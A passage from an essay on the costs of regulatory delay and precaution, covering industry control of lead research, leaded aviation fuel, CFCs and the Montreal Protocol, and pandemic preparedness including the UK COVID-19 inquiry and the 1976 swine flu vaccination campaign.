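Industry control of research explains the delay until the mid-1960s better than official timidity does. The Kehoe rule required proof of harm, and the companies that stood to lose from such proof paid for nearly all the studies that could have provided it. In 1943 the Boston doctor Randolph Byers reported that children who had survived lead poisoning had lasting behavioural problems. Kovarik writes that the lead industry responded by offering him research money and then threatening to sue. The government sometimes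 helped the industry, as in 1936, when the Federal Trade Commission barred Ethyl's competitors from saying that leaded petrol was dangerous. There was also no strong regulator, since the Surgeon General could investigate and advise but had no power to ban a fuel.

After that, governments had independent evidence but still moved at different speeds. In 1971 Britain and West Germany both decided, on scientific advice, to reduce lead in petrol. West Germany cut its limit to 0.4 grams a litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, at little cost to its economy. Britain planned to reach 0.4 by 1976, postponed that cut, and chose the 0.15 limit only in 1981. In Needleman and Gee's chapter, Nigel Haigh, a specialist in European environmental policy, suggests that Britain's slower pace may have had to do with its lead additive plant, the largest in Europe. The additive's manufacturer later admitted to bribing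 foreign officials to keep buying it. More research could not have prevented this part of the delay, because the British government had much the same evidence as the German one.

### Lead in aviation fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded petrol, with up to about 2 grams of lead a gallon, nearly as much as American car fuel had in 1973. Airborne lead in the United States has fallen 99% since 1980, according to EPA, but AAAE's *Regulatory Alert*, a bulletin for airport managers, notes that these aircraft now emit 70% of the lead still entering the air each year. In October 2023 EPA formally found that their emissions endanger public health, but the finding did not itself restrict any fuel. EPA's *Regulations for Lead Emissions from Aircraft* explains that the agency must now set emission standards and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must regulate the fuel.

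Replacing lead is riskier in an aircraft than in a car, because severe knock can destroy an engine in flight. On 30 July, the FAA (2026) released a plan that aims to end the use of leaded fuel by 2030 but requires airports to keep selling it until safe substitutes are widely available. The agency is testing three unleaded fuels. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) reports that none of the three developers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, so a pilot who flies between regions might not find a compatible one. Every aircraft will need a new label and paperwork, and some will need engine changes.

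Alaska, where many villages depend on small aircraft, has until 2032. The FAA has indicated that both deadlines may slip, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news service. Ryan (2026) reported in November, in *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots' Input on Unleaded Avgas*, that Congress's auditors were asking Alaskan pilots about fuel supplies and operating costs.

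## The case that delay costs more: ozone depletion

Thomas Midgley, whose team found the lead additive for petrol, also led the work that produced the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant in 1928. Refrigerators of the time ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and killed people. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners and spray cans, and used them to make plastic foam and clean circuit boards. By 1974 companies were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, more than half of which went into spray cans.

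People who favour early action cite the case in two incompatible ways. Some say governments neglected a warning for 13 years, while others call the case the best example of governments acting before they had proof.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

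CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with anything near the ground, so they drift upward over several years. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second frees the chlorine atom, so the cycle can start again. One atom can destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

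The process runs much faster over Antarctica. A ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air, and thin clouds form in it. Stable chlorine compounds turn into forms that sunlight easily splits on the surfaces of the cloud particles. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at some heights within weeks. This creates the ozone hole, a region of very thin ozone that closes when the vortex breaks up.

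CFCs last a long time because ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them down only high in the stratosphere, and only a small share of the air is there at any time. The average lifetime is about 50 years for CFC-11 and 100 years for CFC-12. Of a tonne of CFC-12 that leaked in 1974, about 600 kilograms were still in the air 50 years later. The damage therefore declines only slowly after production stops.

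### From the first warning to the treaty

In 1973 the British chemist James Lovelock reported finding CFC-11 in the air all over the Atlantic and wrote that it posed "no conceivable hazard". The following June, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, published a paper predicting that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone. They based the prediction on laboratory chemistry, as nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

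American shoppers reacted before their government did, and sales of CFC sprays fell by more than half. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community only capped its production capacity and asked for a 30% cut in aerosol use. World CFC production fell until the early 1980s, then climbed back to about its 1974 level by 1987 as demand grew for refrigeration, foam and solvents.

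In 1980 EPA proposed limits on those other uses, but the Reagan administration let the plan lapse. The scientific case also seemed to be weakening. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions stayed constant:

| Year of estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

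In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Scientists had foreseen the threat in the 1970s, but by the mid-1980s it had proved far worse than forecast, according to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020).

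In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them only to research and further talks. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze the production and use of CFCs at 1986 levels and required rich countries to cut them by half by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

The Montreal Protocol let its members tighten the limits as the science changed. They agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries stopped in 2010. Every country has now joined the treaty.

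### Was it delay or precaution?

In 1987 scientists had three competing explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole: chlorine, a change in air circulation, and nitrogen compounds produced by a peak in solar activity. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later wrote that the delegates did not discuss the hole because nobody could yet say what had caused it. On the day they signed the protocol, a research aircraft flew into the polar vortex and found that ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. Scientists announced the results two weeks later.

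The governments therefore signed before the decisive evidence came in, and after a decade in which the official forecasts had mostly become less alarming. Nobody had shown any rise in ultraviolet light at the ground. On this basis, *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* calls the treaty part of "a concerted and speedy human response". The response was speedy compared with the one to leaded petrol, where the wait lasted half a century.

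But the treaty that governments signed on incomplete evidence was too weak. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated how each version of the treaty would affect skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe. With no controls, the rate would have quadrupled by 2100. Under the 1987 terms, it would have doubled. Under the terms agreed in Copenhagen in 1992, it would peak at almost 10% above its former level around the middle of this century and then decline. Most of the protection thus came from decisions governments made after scientists had shown that chlorine was to blame.

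Industry's behaviour is also evidence of delay. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. This again followed the Kehoe rule, under which a product stays on sale until critics prove it harmful. Around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely, DuPont stopped researching substitutes. It resumed in 1986, when controls looked likely again. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. The company kept its promise, but it had lost several years of research on substitutes.

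The European Environment Agency includes ozone among its late lessons and asks whether the warning of 1974 could have led to earlier action at a lower overall cost. It concedes that people were "taken by surprise", since the hazard was not known until it was too late to prevent lasting effects. That is a fair description of the ozone hole itself, but it does not excuse the failure to act on spray cans. The United States had shown by 1980 that cheap alternatives worked, yet in 1986 aerosols still used roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs.

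The American ban on CFC aerosols in 1978 was precautionary, and so was the decision to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Between the two, governments underreacted, mostly those of Europe and Japan on aerosols and all of them on other uses of CFCs. How serious this was depends on what effect the extra CFCs had.

### Worlds without the treaty

Several groups have used computer models of the atmosphere to estimate what would have happened if nobody had restricted CFCs. In the best known of these "world avoided" studies, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled by 2060 in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live.

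Paul Young and colleagues (2021) added the effect on plants, which grow more slowly under strong ultraviolet light and so absorb less carbon dioxide. They estimated that by the end of the century plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, enough to warm the world by a further 0.5 to 1 °C. The experiments behind this estimate used much smaller increases in ultraviolet light than the model produced, so the range is probably too narrow.

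These studies measure the value of acting eventually rather than never. Growth of 3% a year from 1987 to 2065 multiplies production by ten, and it is hard to believe that governments would have let a third or a half of the ozone disappear without acting. If the alternative to the 1987 treaty was a similar treaty in 1997, the 67% figure greatly overstates the benefit of signing in 1987.

Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) avoided most of this problem by simulating only the years up to 2013. They combined the actual weather of those years with the chlorine levels that would have built up without the treaty. The Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. A deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011, and ozone loss at northern mid-latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%. This is the strongest evidence that the treaty prevented serious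 harm within a generation, because it relies on only 26 years of hypothetical emissions.

Estimates of cancer cases depend on the same choice of period. EPA calculated in 2020 that the strengthened treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million deaths from it and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The agency assumed that CFC use would otherwise have kept growing and that people would have spent as much time in the sun as before. If ultraviolet light had reached the level Newman projected for 2060, many people would surely have covered up or stayed indoors, which would also have been a loss but would have led to fewer cancers.

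Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013), who looked only as far as 2030, found that the treaty would by then be preventing about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide, 14% of the number that would otherwise occur. Most skin cancers are easy to treat, so the number of deaths prevented would be a small fraction of the 2 million.

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty has slowed global warming, though hardly any of the negotiators in Montreal had this aim. According to *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*, a 2020 review by a United Nations panel, it has prevented between a quarter and a third of the rise in average air temperature that would otherwise have occurred, depending on the period.

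### What the thirteen years cost

There seems to be no sound estimate of the harm from waiting between 1974 and 1987. The world-avoided studies compare the treaty with no treaty, rather than with an earlier one, so they don't measure this harm. The European Environment Agency expected "some thousands of extra skin cancers" over 50 years, but that figure covers CFCs from every period and looks much too low.

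In 2017–2020, ozone outside the polar regions was 2% below its 1964–1980 average, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*. A common rule of thumb is that each lasting 1% loss of ozone eventually raises the rate of the common skin cancers by about 2%, so the remaining depletion would mean about 4% more skin cancer. Somewhat more than 10,000 Americans die of skin cancer each year, so a rough limit on the American deaths from this depletion is 4% of that, or about 400 a year.

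The delay caused only part of this harm. Companies made around 9 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 between 1974 and 1987, perhaps two-fifths of all they ever made. No realistic policy would have prevented all of that production, since hospitals and food shops needed refrigeration and substitutes did not exist yet. The delay may therefore be causing about 100 American deaths a year now and more worldwide, and it may have caused more each year in the 1990s, when depletion was at its worst. This harm is serious, but much smaller than the damage from leaded petrol.

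The extra warming may have been worse. Over a century, those 9 million tonnes trap about as much heat as 70 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly two years of the world's present emissions, though the loss of ozone offsets some of this warming. If earlier action had prevented half, it would have avoided the equivalent of nearly a year of present carbon dioxide emissions. The warming was also foreseeable, since Veerabhadran Ramanathan had pointed out in 1975 that CFCs warm the planet.

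Delay also risked much worse damage than occurred. Officials in 1980 did not know that polar clouds would make chlorine so destructive, and the chemistry could have turned out even worse. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and industry had chosen chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, observed that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, an ozone hole could have opened everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s.

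### Cheaper than expected

During the debate, American industry warned that the country owned $135 billion worth of equipment that depended on CFCs. Much of that equipment ran on recycled or stockpiled CFCs until it wore out.

In 1988 EPA estimated that a 50% cut in CFCs would cost $3.55 per kilogram avoided. By 1993 it estimated that a complete phase-out on a faster timetable would cost $2.45 per kilogram, even though a stricter rule usually costs more per kilogram because the cheapest cuts come first. Both figures are forecasts, but James Hammitt (2000) compared earlier forecasts with the prices buyers later paid and found that the forecasts had overstated the cost of limiting CFC-11 and CFC-12.

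Some firms even saved money. Spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which are flammable but cheaper than CFCs. By one estimate, the American aerosol ban saved $165 million in 1983 alone. The Canadian telephone-equipment maker Northern Telecom spent about $1 million to eliminate CFC solvents and saved about $4 million on chemicals and waste disposal. A precaution that saves money is worth taking even if the danger does not exist, so its break-even probability is zero. Nobody could be sure in 1974 that replacing CFCs would save money, but governments that waited after 1980 had the American figures.

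A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion worldwide from 1987 to 2060. It estimated the avoided damage to fisheries, crops and materials at $459 billion, not counting 333,500 fewer deaths from skin cancer.

One part of the phase-out, the US ban on the common albuterol inhaler with CFCs, was probably an overreaction. Asthma inhalers used such a tiny share of the world's CFCs that the gain for the ozone layer was negligible, and the treaty had exempted them for years. When the ban took effect at the end of 2008, cheap generic versions disappeared. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that insured patients' average payment per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban.

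The substitutes also brought a risk of their own. Many manufacturers moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete it at all. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down as well, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

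### Why countries could agree

Conditions were unusually good for reaching agreement on the Montreal Protocol, which is a popular model for other treaties, including proposed ones on AI. Around 20 companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes. Once American controls looked likely, DuPont preferred a treaty that would bind its foreign competitors too.

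Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the treaty succeeded mainly because it was so clearly in America's own interest. He relies on EPA figures that the economist Scott Barrett set out in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003):

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All countries follow the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States acts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |

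Nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from preventing more than 5 million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Such a distant forecast is very uncertain, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that the uncertainty hardly matters. The treaty was worth its cost to the United States if the chance of the predicted harm was above 0.6%, or above 6% if EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold. Even acting alone was worth the cost if the chance was above 1.5%, so an American threat to go ahead without other countries, and to restrict their exports, was believable.

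American self-interest cannot explain why other countries joined. A country outside the treaty would have enjoyed the protected ozone layer while still selling CFCs, and factories might have moved there. Barrett attributes the wide membership mainly to the treaty's trade penalties. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell to them, and they had to stop importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs from non-members. Each new member shrank the market open to non-members, which made staying out costlier. The treaty took effect only once countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it, so no early member risked bearing the cost almost alone.

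Barrett and Sunstein are probably both right, about different countries. The United States had enough reason to act without any penalty, while a small exporter of refrigerators did not. China and India needed another inducement, and joined only after rich countries set up a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, according to the United Nations' Ozone Secretariat.

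### When the ozone layer will recover

Governments have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The substances already in the air are clearing much more slowly, because CFCs last so long. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by only about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

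The United Nations publishes a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) summarises it, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by these dates if countries kept to their policies:

| Region | Recovery to 1980 level |
|---|---|
| Antarctic | around 2066 |
| Arctic | 2045 |
| Rest of the world | 2040 |

The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. In early November, NOAA and NASA scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century (CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026)).

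A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, and notes that ozone inside the 2026 hole did not fall as low as in the worst years of the early 2000s.

A better reason for concern is that the treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators left this use unrestricted because they assumed that it would decline and that only 0.5% of the chemicals would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that both assumptions were wrong. Such use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes,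 according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At that rate, recovery at mid-latitudes would be delayed by about seven years, to around 2073. That implies a recovery date of about 2066 without the delay, so the result is not comparable with the 2040 in the table.

Rocket launches could also delay the ozone layer's recovery. Under the faster of two growth scenarios in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, launches would destroy 0.29% of the ozone outside the polar regions, roughly what the layer has been regaining each decade.

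Cheating has been a smaller problem, partly because scientists can detect it by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although legal production had ended. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. If total emissions of CFC-11 had continued at 67,000 tonnes a year, the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole would have been delayed by well over a decade, according to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. Large parts of the world still have no monitoring station close enough to locate such a source. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed building more stations, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on the terms for host countries.

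## The case that delay costs more: pandemic preparedness

In the other four cases, people argued over whether to restrict a product. Preparing for a pandemic instead means paying for laboratories, protective equipment, vaccine research and plans, possibly decades before a virus arrives. A government underreacts if it spends too little beforehand or responds too late once an outbreak has begun. COVID-19 is the usual example of underreaction, including in the AI Futures Project's writing about AI.

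The virus that causes COVID-19 most probably passed to people from animals, though investigators have not ruled out a laboratory accident. The case for preparing for pandemics is the same either way, but an accident would mean that the pandemic was also a failure to regulate a technology.

### The warnings

In September 2019, three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia, *A World at Risk* (2019) warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The report came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel of 15 political leaders and experts that the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up the year before. Its death toll was roughly scaled up from the 1918 flu, which killed as many as 50 million. A binding treaty required countries to be able to detect and contain outbreaks,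 but only a third had the required capacities, and none had fully funded its national plan. The board blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money after a scare and stop when the fear fades.

Others had given similar warnings. In 2016 a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide, and British officials rehearsed for a flu pandemic and a coronavirus outbreak. But nobody could predict when a pandemic would come, and bird flu in 2005 and swine flu in 2009 had done less harm than many people feared. A finance ministry in 2019 had good reason to expect a pandemic eventually, but not within months.

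The board estimated that acceptable readiness would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, or about $8 billion to $15 billion worldwide. It also cited an estimate that a narrower programme to strengthen human and animal health systems would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and bring benefits of more than $30 billion. That benefit looks too high. The World Bank expected a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic to cost $3 trillion. If that happened once a century, the average loss would be $30 billion a year, and the programme would have to prevent all of it to save that much. Even at the higher cost, though, the programme would pay for itself by preventing about a ninth of the loss.

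### What COVID-19 cost

Official counts of COVID-19 deaths miss people who were never tested, so researchers estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect from earlier years. The WHO estimated 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated 18.2 million for the same two years. The Economist's model, which continues into 2024, gives about 27 million, with a very wide margin of error because many poor countries do not register deaths reliably. In Britain, more than 235,000 people had died with COVID-19 by the end of 2023, according to *Government failed public by preparing for wrong pandemic* (Thomas, 2024).

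In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that world output through the end of 2024 would fall a total of $13.8 trillion short of its pre-pandemic forecast. That is more than four times the loss the World Bank had predicted for a repeat of the 1918 flu, although COVID-19 killed a much smaller share of the population. The same sum would pay for the board's readiness budget for about 900 to 1,700 years.

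This comparison, popular with advocates of preparedness, doesn't show how much of the loss the spending would have prevented. A loss of $13.8 trillion once a century averages $138 billion a year. Spending $15 billion a year would be worthwhile, even without counting the deaths, if it cut the loss by 11%.

### Whether preparation would have helped

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had some of the highest Covid-19 death rates in the rich world. A 2022 study of 177 countries in the *Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

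The scores may have been flawed, since they counted plans and laboratories whether or not politicians used them. A later study that adjusted for the age of each population found that countries with better scores had fewer excess deaths.

South Korea is a more persuasive example. MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, and the government responded by expanding contact tracing and changing the law so that new tests could reach laboratories quickly. The country contained a second MERS threat in 2018. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 900 South Koreans and 350,000 Americans, a death rate about 60 times as high in the United States. Closed borders, a habit of wearing masks and tolerance of surveillance explain some of the gap, but it is so large that an 11% saving from better preparation seems a modest hope.

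Vaccine research before 2020 also helped, and the evidence for it is stronger than for any other form of preparation. American government scientists working on MERS had learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year of use, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths.

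### Findings of the inquiries

Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, led an independent review of the response to Covid-19 at the request of WHO's member countries. Their Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in May 2021 that governments could have prevented the disaster. It found that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. Even after the declaration, most governments waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. The eight days therefore probably mattered less than the lost month.

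The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, is far more detailed. Its *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) introduced the findings on the years before the pandemic. Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that its emergency planning "failed the citizens of all four nations", as The Independent reported. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about flu. Officials assumed that nobody could stop a flu pandemic from spreading, so they planned to cope with many deaths and gave little thought to mass testing, tracing or quarantine. Thomas reports that Hallett partly blamed groupthink among ministers' advisers.

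Lack of readiness was also expensive. The inquiry's report on procurement found that the government had wasted about £10 billion in the scramble for protective equipment (McKeon, 2026, *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds*). Much of the equipment was defective or never used (The Irish Times, 2026, *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic*). At $2 per person per year, the wasted money would have paid for nearly a century of British preparedness, though a rich country with a proper stockpile would spend more than that. Some of the waste was unavoidable by April 2020, when nurses were short of gowns and every government was bidding for the same supplies, so it was sensible to order too much.

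Hospitals had little spare capacity either. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) summarises Hallett's finding that the health service "came close to collapse".

### A lockdown one week late

The inquiry's most disputed conclusion is about the government's response in March 2020. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), Hallett judged the response "too little, too late" and said a lockdown on 16 March would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July.

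The number comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They built a model that moves people of each age group through stages of infection, hospital care, recovery and death. They fitted it to English records of deaths, hospital patients, swab tests and blood surveys, then reran it with different dates for the lockdown:

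| Start of lockdown | First-wave deaths in England | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

Given the range for the earlier lockdown, it could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. The inquiry's summary omitted this range and stated that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000. Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved the voluntary measures forward by a week as well as the lockdown, so the 23,000 estimates the effect of introducing both a week sooner. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding, which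 he said rested on all the evidence (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

A more fundamental criticism had appeared years earlier. The Knock model let the trend in transmission change on only 12 dates, which the modellers had chosen to match government announcements and measures, so its results would tend to attribute changes in transmission to the announcements. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model with a flexible curve and corrected some of its assumptions about the timing of illness. They found that R, the average number of people each infected person infects, had probably fallen below one some days before the lockdown, so infections were already declining. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, had reached the same result by working backwards from the dates of deaths. Wood and Wit concluded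 that there was "no sound basis" for using the Knock model to estimate how many people a different lockdown date would have saved.

Another critic, the economist David Paton, goes further in UnHerd (2025), citing a review that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3% on average. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reports a complaint by the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that the modelling was not peer-reviewed. Their complaint is wrong, since a scientific journal published the Knock study in July 2021.

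Wood's results weaken the case for compulsion much more than the case for speed. If infections were falling before 23 March, the advice of 16 March, school closures and people's own fear had already reversed the epidemic's growth, and all three could have come sooner. Infections in England were doubling every three or four days in early March, so a week of growth multiplied them by about four. Starting the decline a week earlier would have prevented roughly three-quarters of the infections, whichever measure caused it. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reaches a similar answer with a simpler model. It estimates that locking down a week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by 34,000 by 1 June, and shortened full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

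The figure of 23,000 deaths is an estimate, and it assumes that people would have responded to the same measures a week earlier, when there were fewer deaths on the news to frighten them. Some would not have. It is still reasonable to believe that the delay caused many thousands of deaths.

Delay also made the restrictions harsher. Hallett found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the voluntary measures had started sooner. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, she blames the governments' own "acts and omissions" for leaving them no choice but to lock down. The governments repeated the mistake in the autumn. Scientific advisers recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September 2020. The prime minister declined, and England went into a four-week lockdown in November.

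Paton also complains that the inquiry never weighed the harm lockdowns did. Wood and Wit make a related point, citing estimates that the British population lost some 9 million life-years to the economic slump of 2008 and would have lost about 3 million to a nearly uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic. But much of the 2020 slump would have happened without any lockdown. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to American businesses fell by 60% that spring and that legal orders accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. Sweden, the critics' favourite example, ended the pandemic with low excess mortality, but in the first half of 2020 its COVID-19 death rate was about ten times Norway's.

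The complaint is strongest about school closures. Children were at very little risk from the virus, and most British pupils missed months of classes. Hallett herself found that none of the four governments had looked seriously enough at what closing schools would do to children.

### The swine flu that never came

The best-known overreaction to a pandemic threat began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus. One died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner confirmed only four of the alleged false alarms they examined, including the American response to this virus.

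Experts had several reasons to expect the worst. New flu strains typically appeared at a low level late in one season and returned in force the next. The United States had suffered epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle. Another theory was that deadly strains came back every 60 or 70 years, and the 1918 pandemic was almost 60 years earlier. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. But a cycle inferred from three epidemics is weak evidence, and none of these patterns independently confirmed that the Fort Dix virus was spreading.

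When the government's vaccine advisers met in March, one of them, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. He thought officials should be careful about injecting foreign material into 200 million people. The committee barely discussed the idea. By some accounts David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), considered it with a few members during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. There was a precedent in 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks began.

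Sencer then wrote a memorandum with four options, ranging from leaving the matter to drug companies to a fully federal vaccination campaign. None of the options was to make the vaccine and wait before using it. He recommended that the federal government buy 200 million doses and that the states administer them.

On 24 March 1976 President Ford met the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously to go ahead with mass vaccination against swine flu. Several later said that Ford seemed to have decided already. He asked Congress for $135 million and later explained, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion, so even a few per cent chance of a repeat would have justified the spending.

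The evidence then began to change. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. Monkeys became only mildly ill. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and backed the programme at Ford's meeting, now favoured stockpiling the vaccine. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Sencer later said that officials had reconsidered the programme three times, but vaccination began on 1 October.

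In ten weeks, 40 million people received the swine flu vaccine. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and six of the patients had died. The disorder was clearly more common among vaccinated people, and the CDC suspended the programme. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would mean about 400 extra cases. Swine flu did not appear anywhere that winter.

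The federal government spent over $100 million on the campaign, and the states spent about $24 million. Afterward, Sencer lost his job and more than 4,100 lawsuits were filed. The government paid $83 million in compensation on top of its legal costs.

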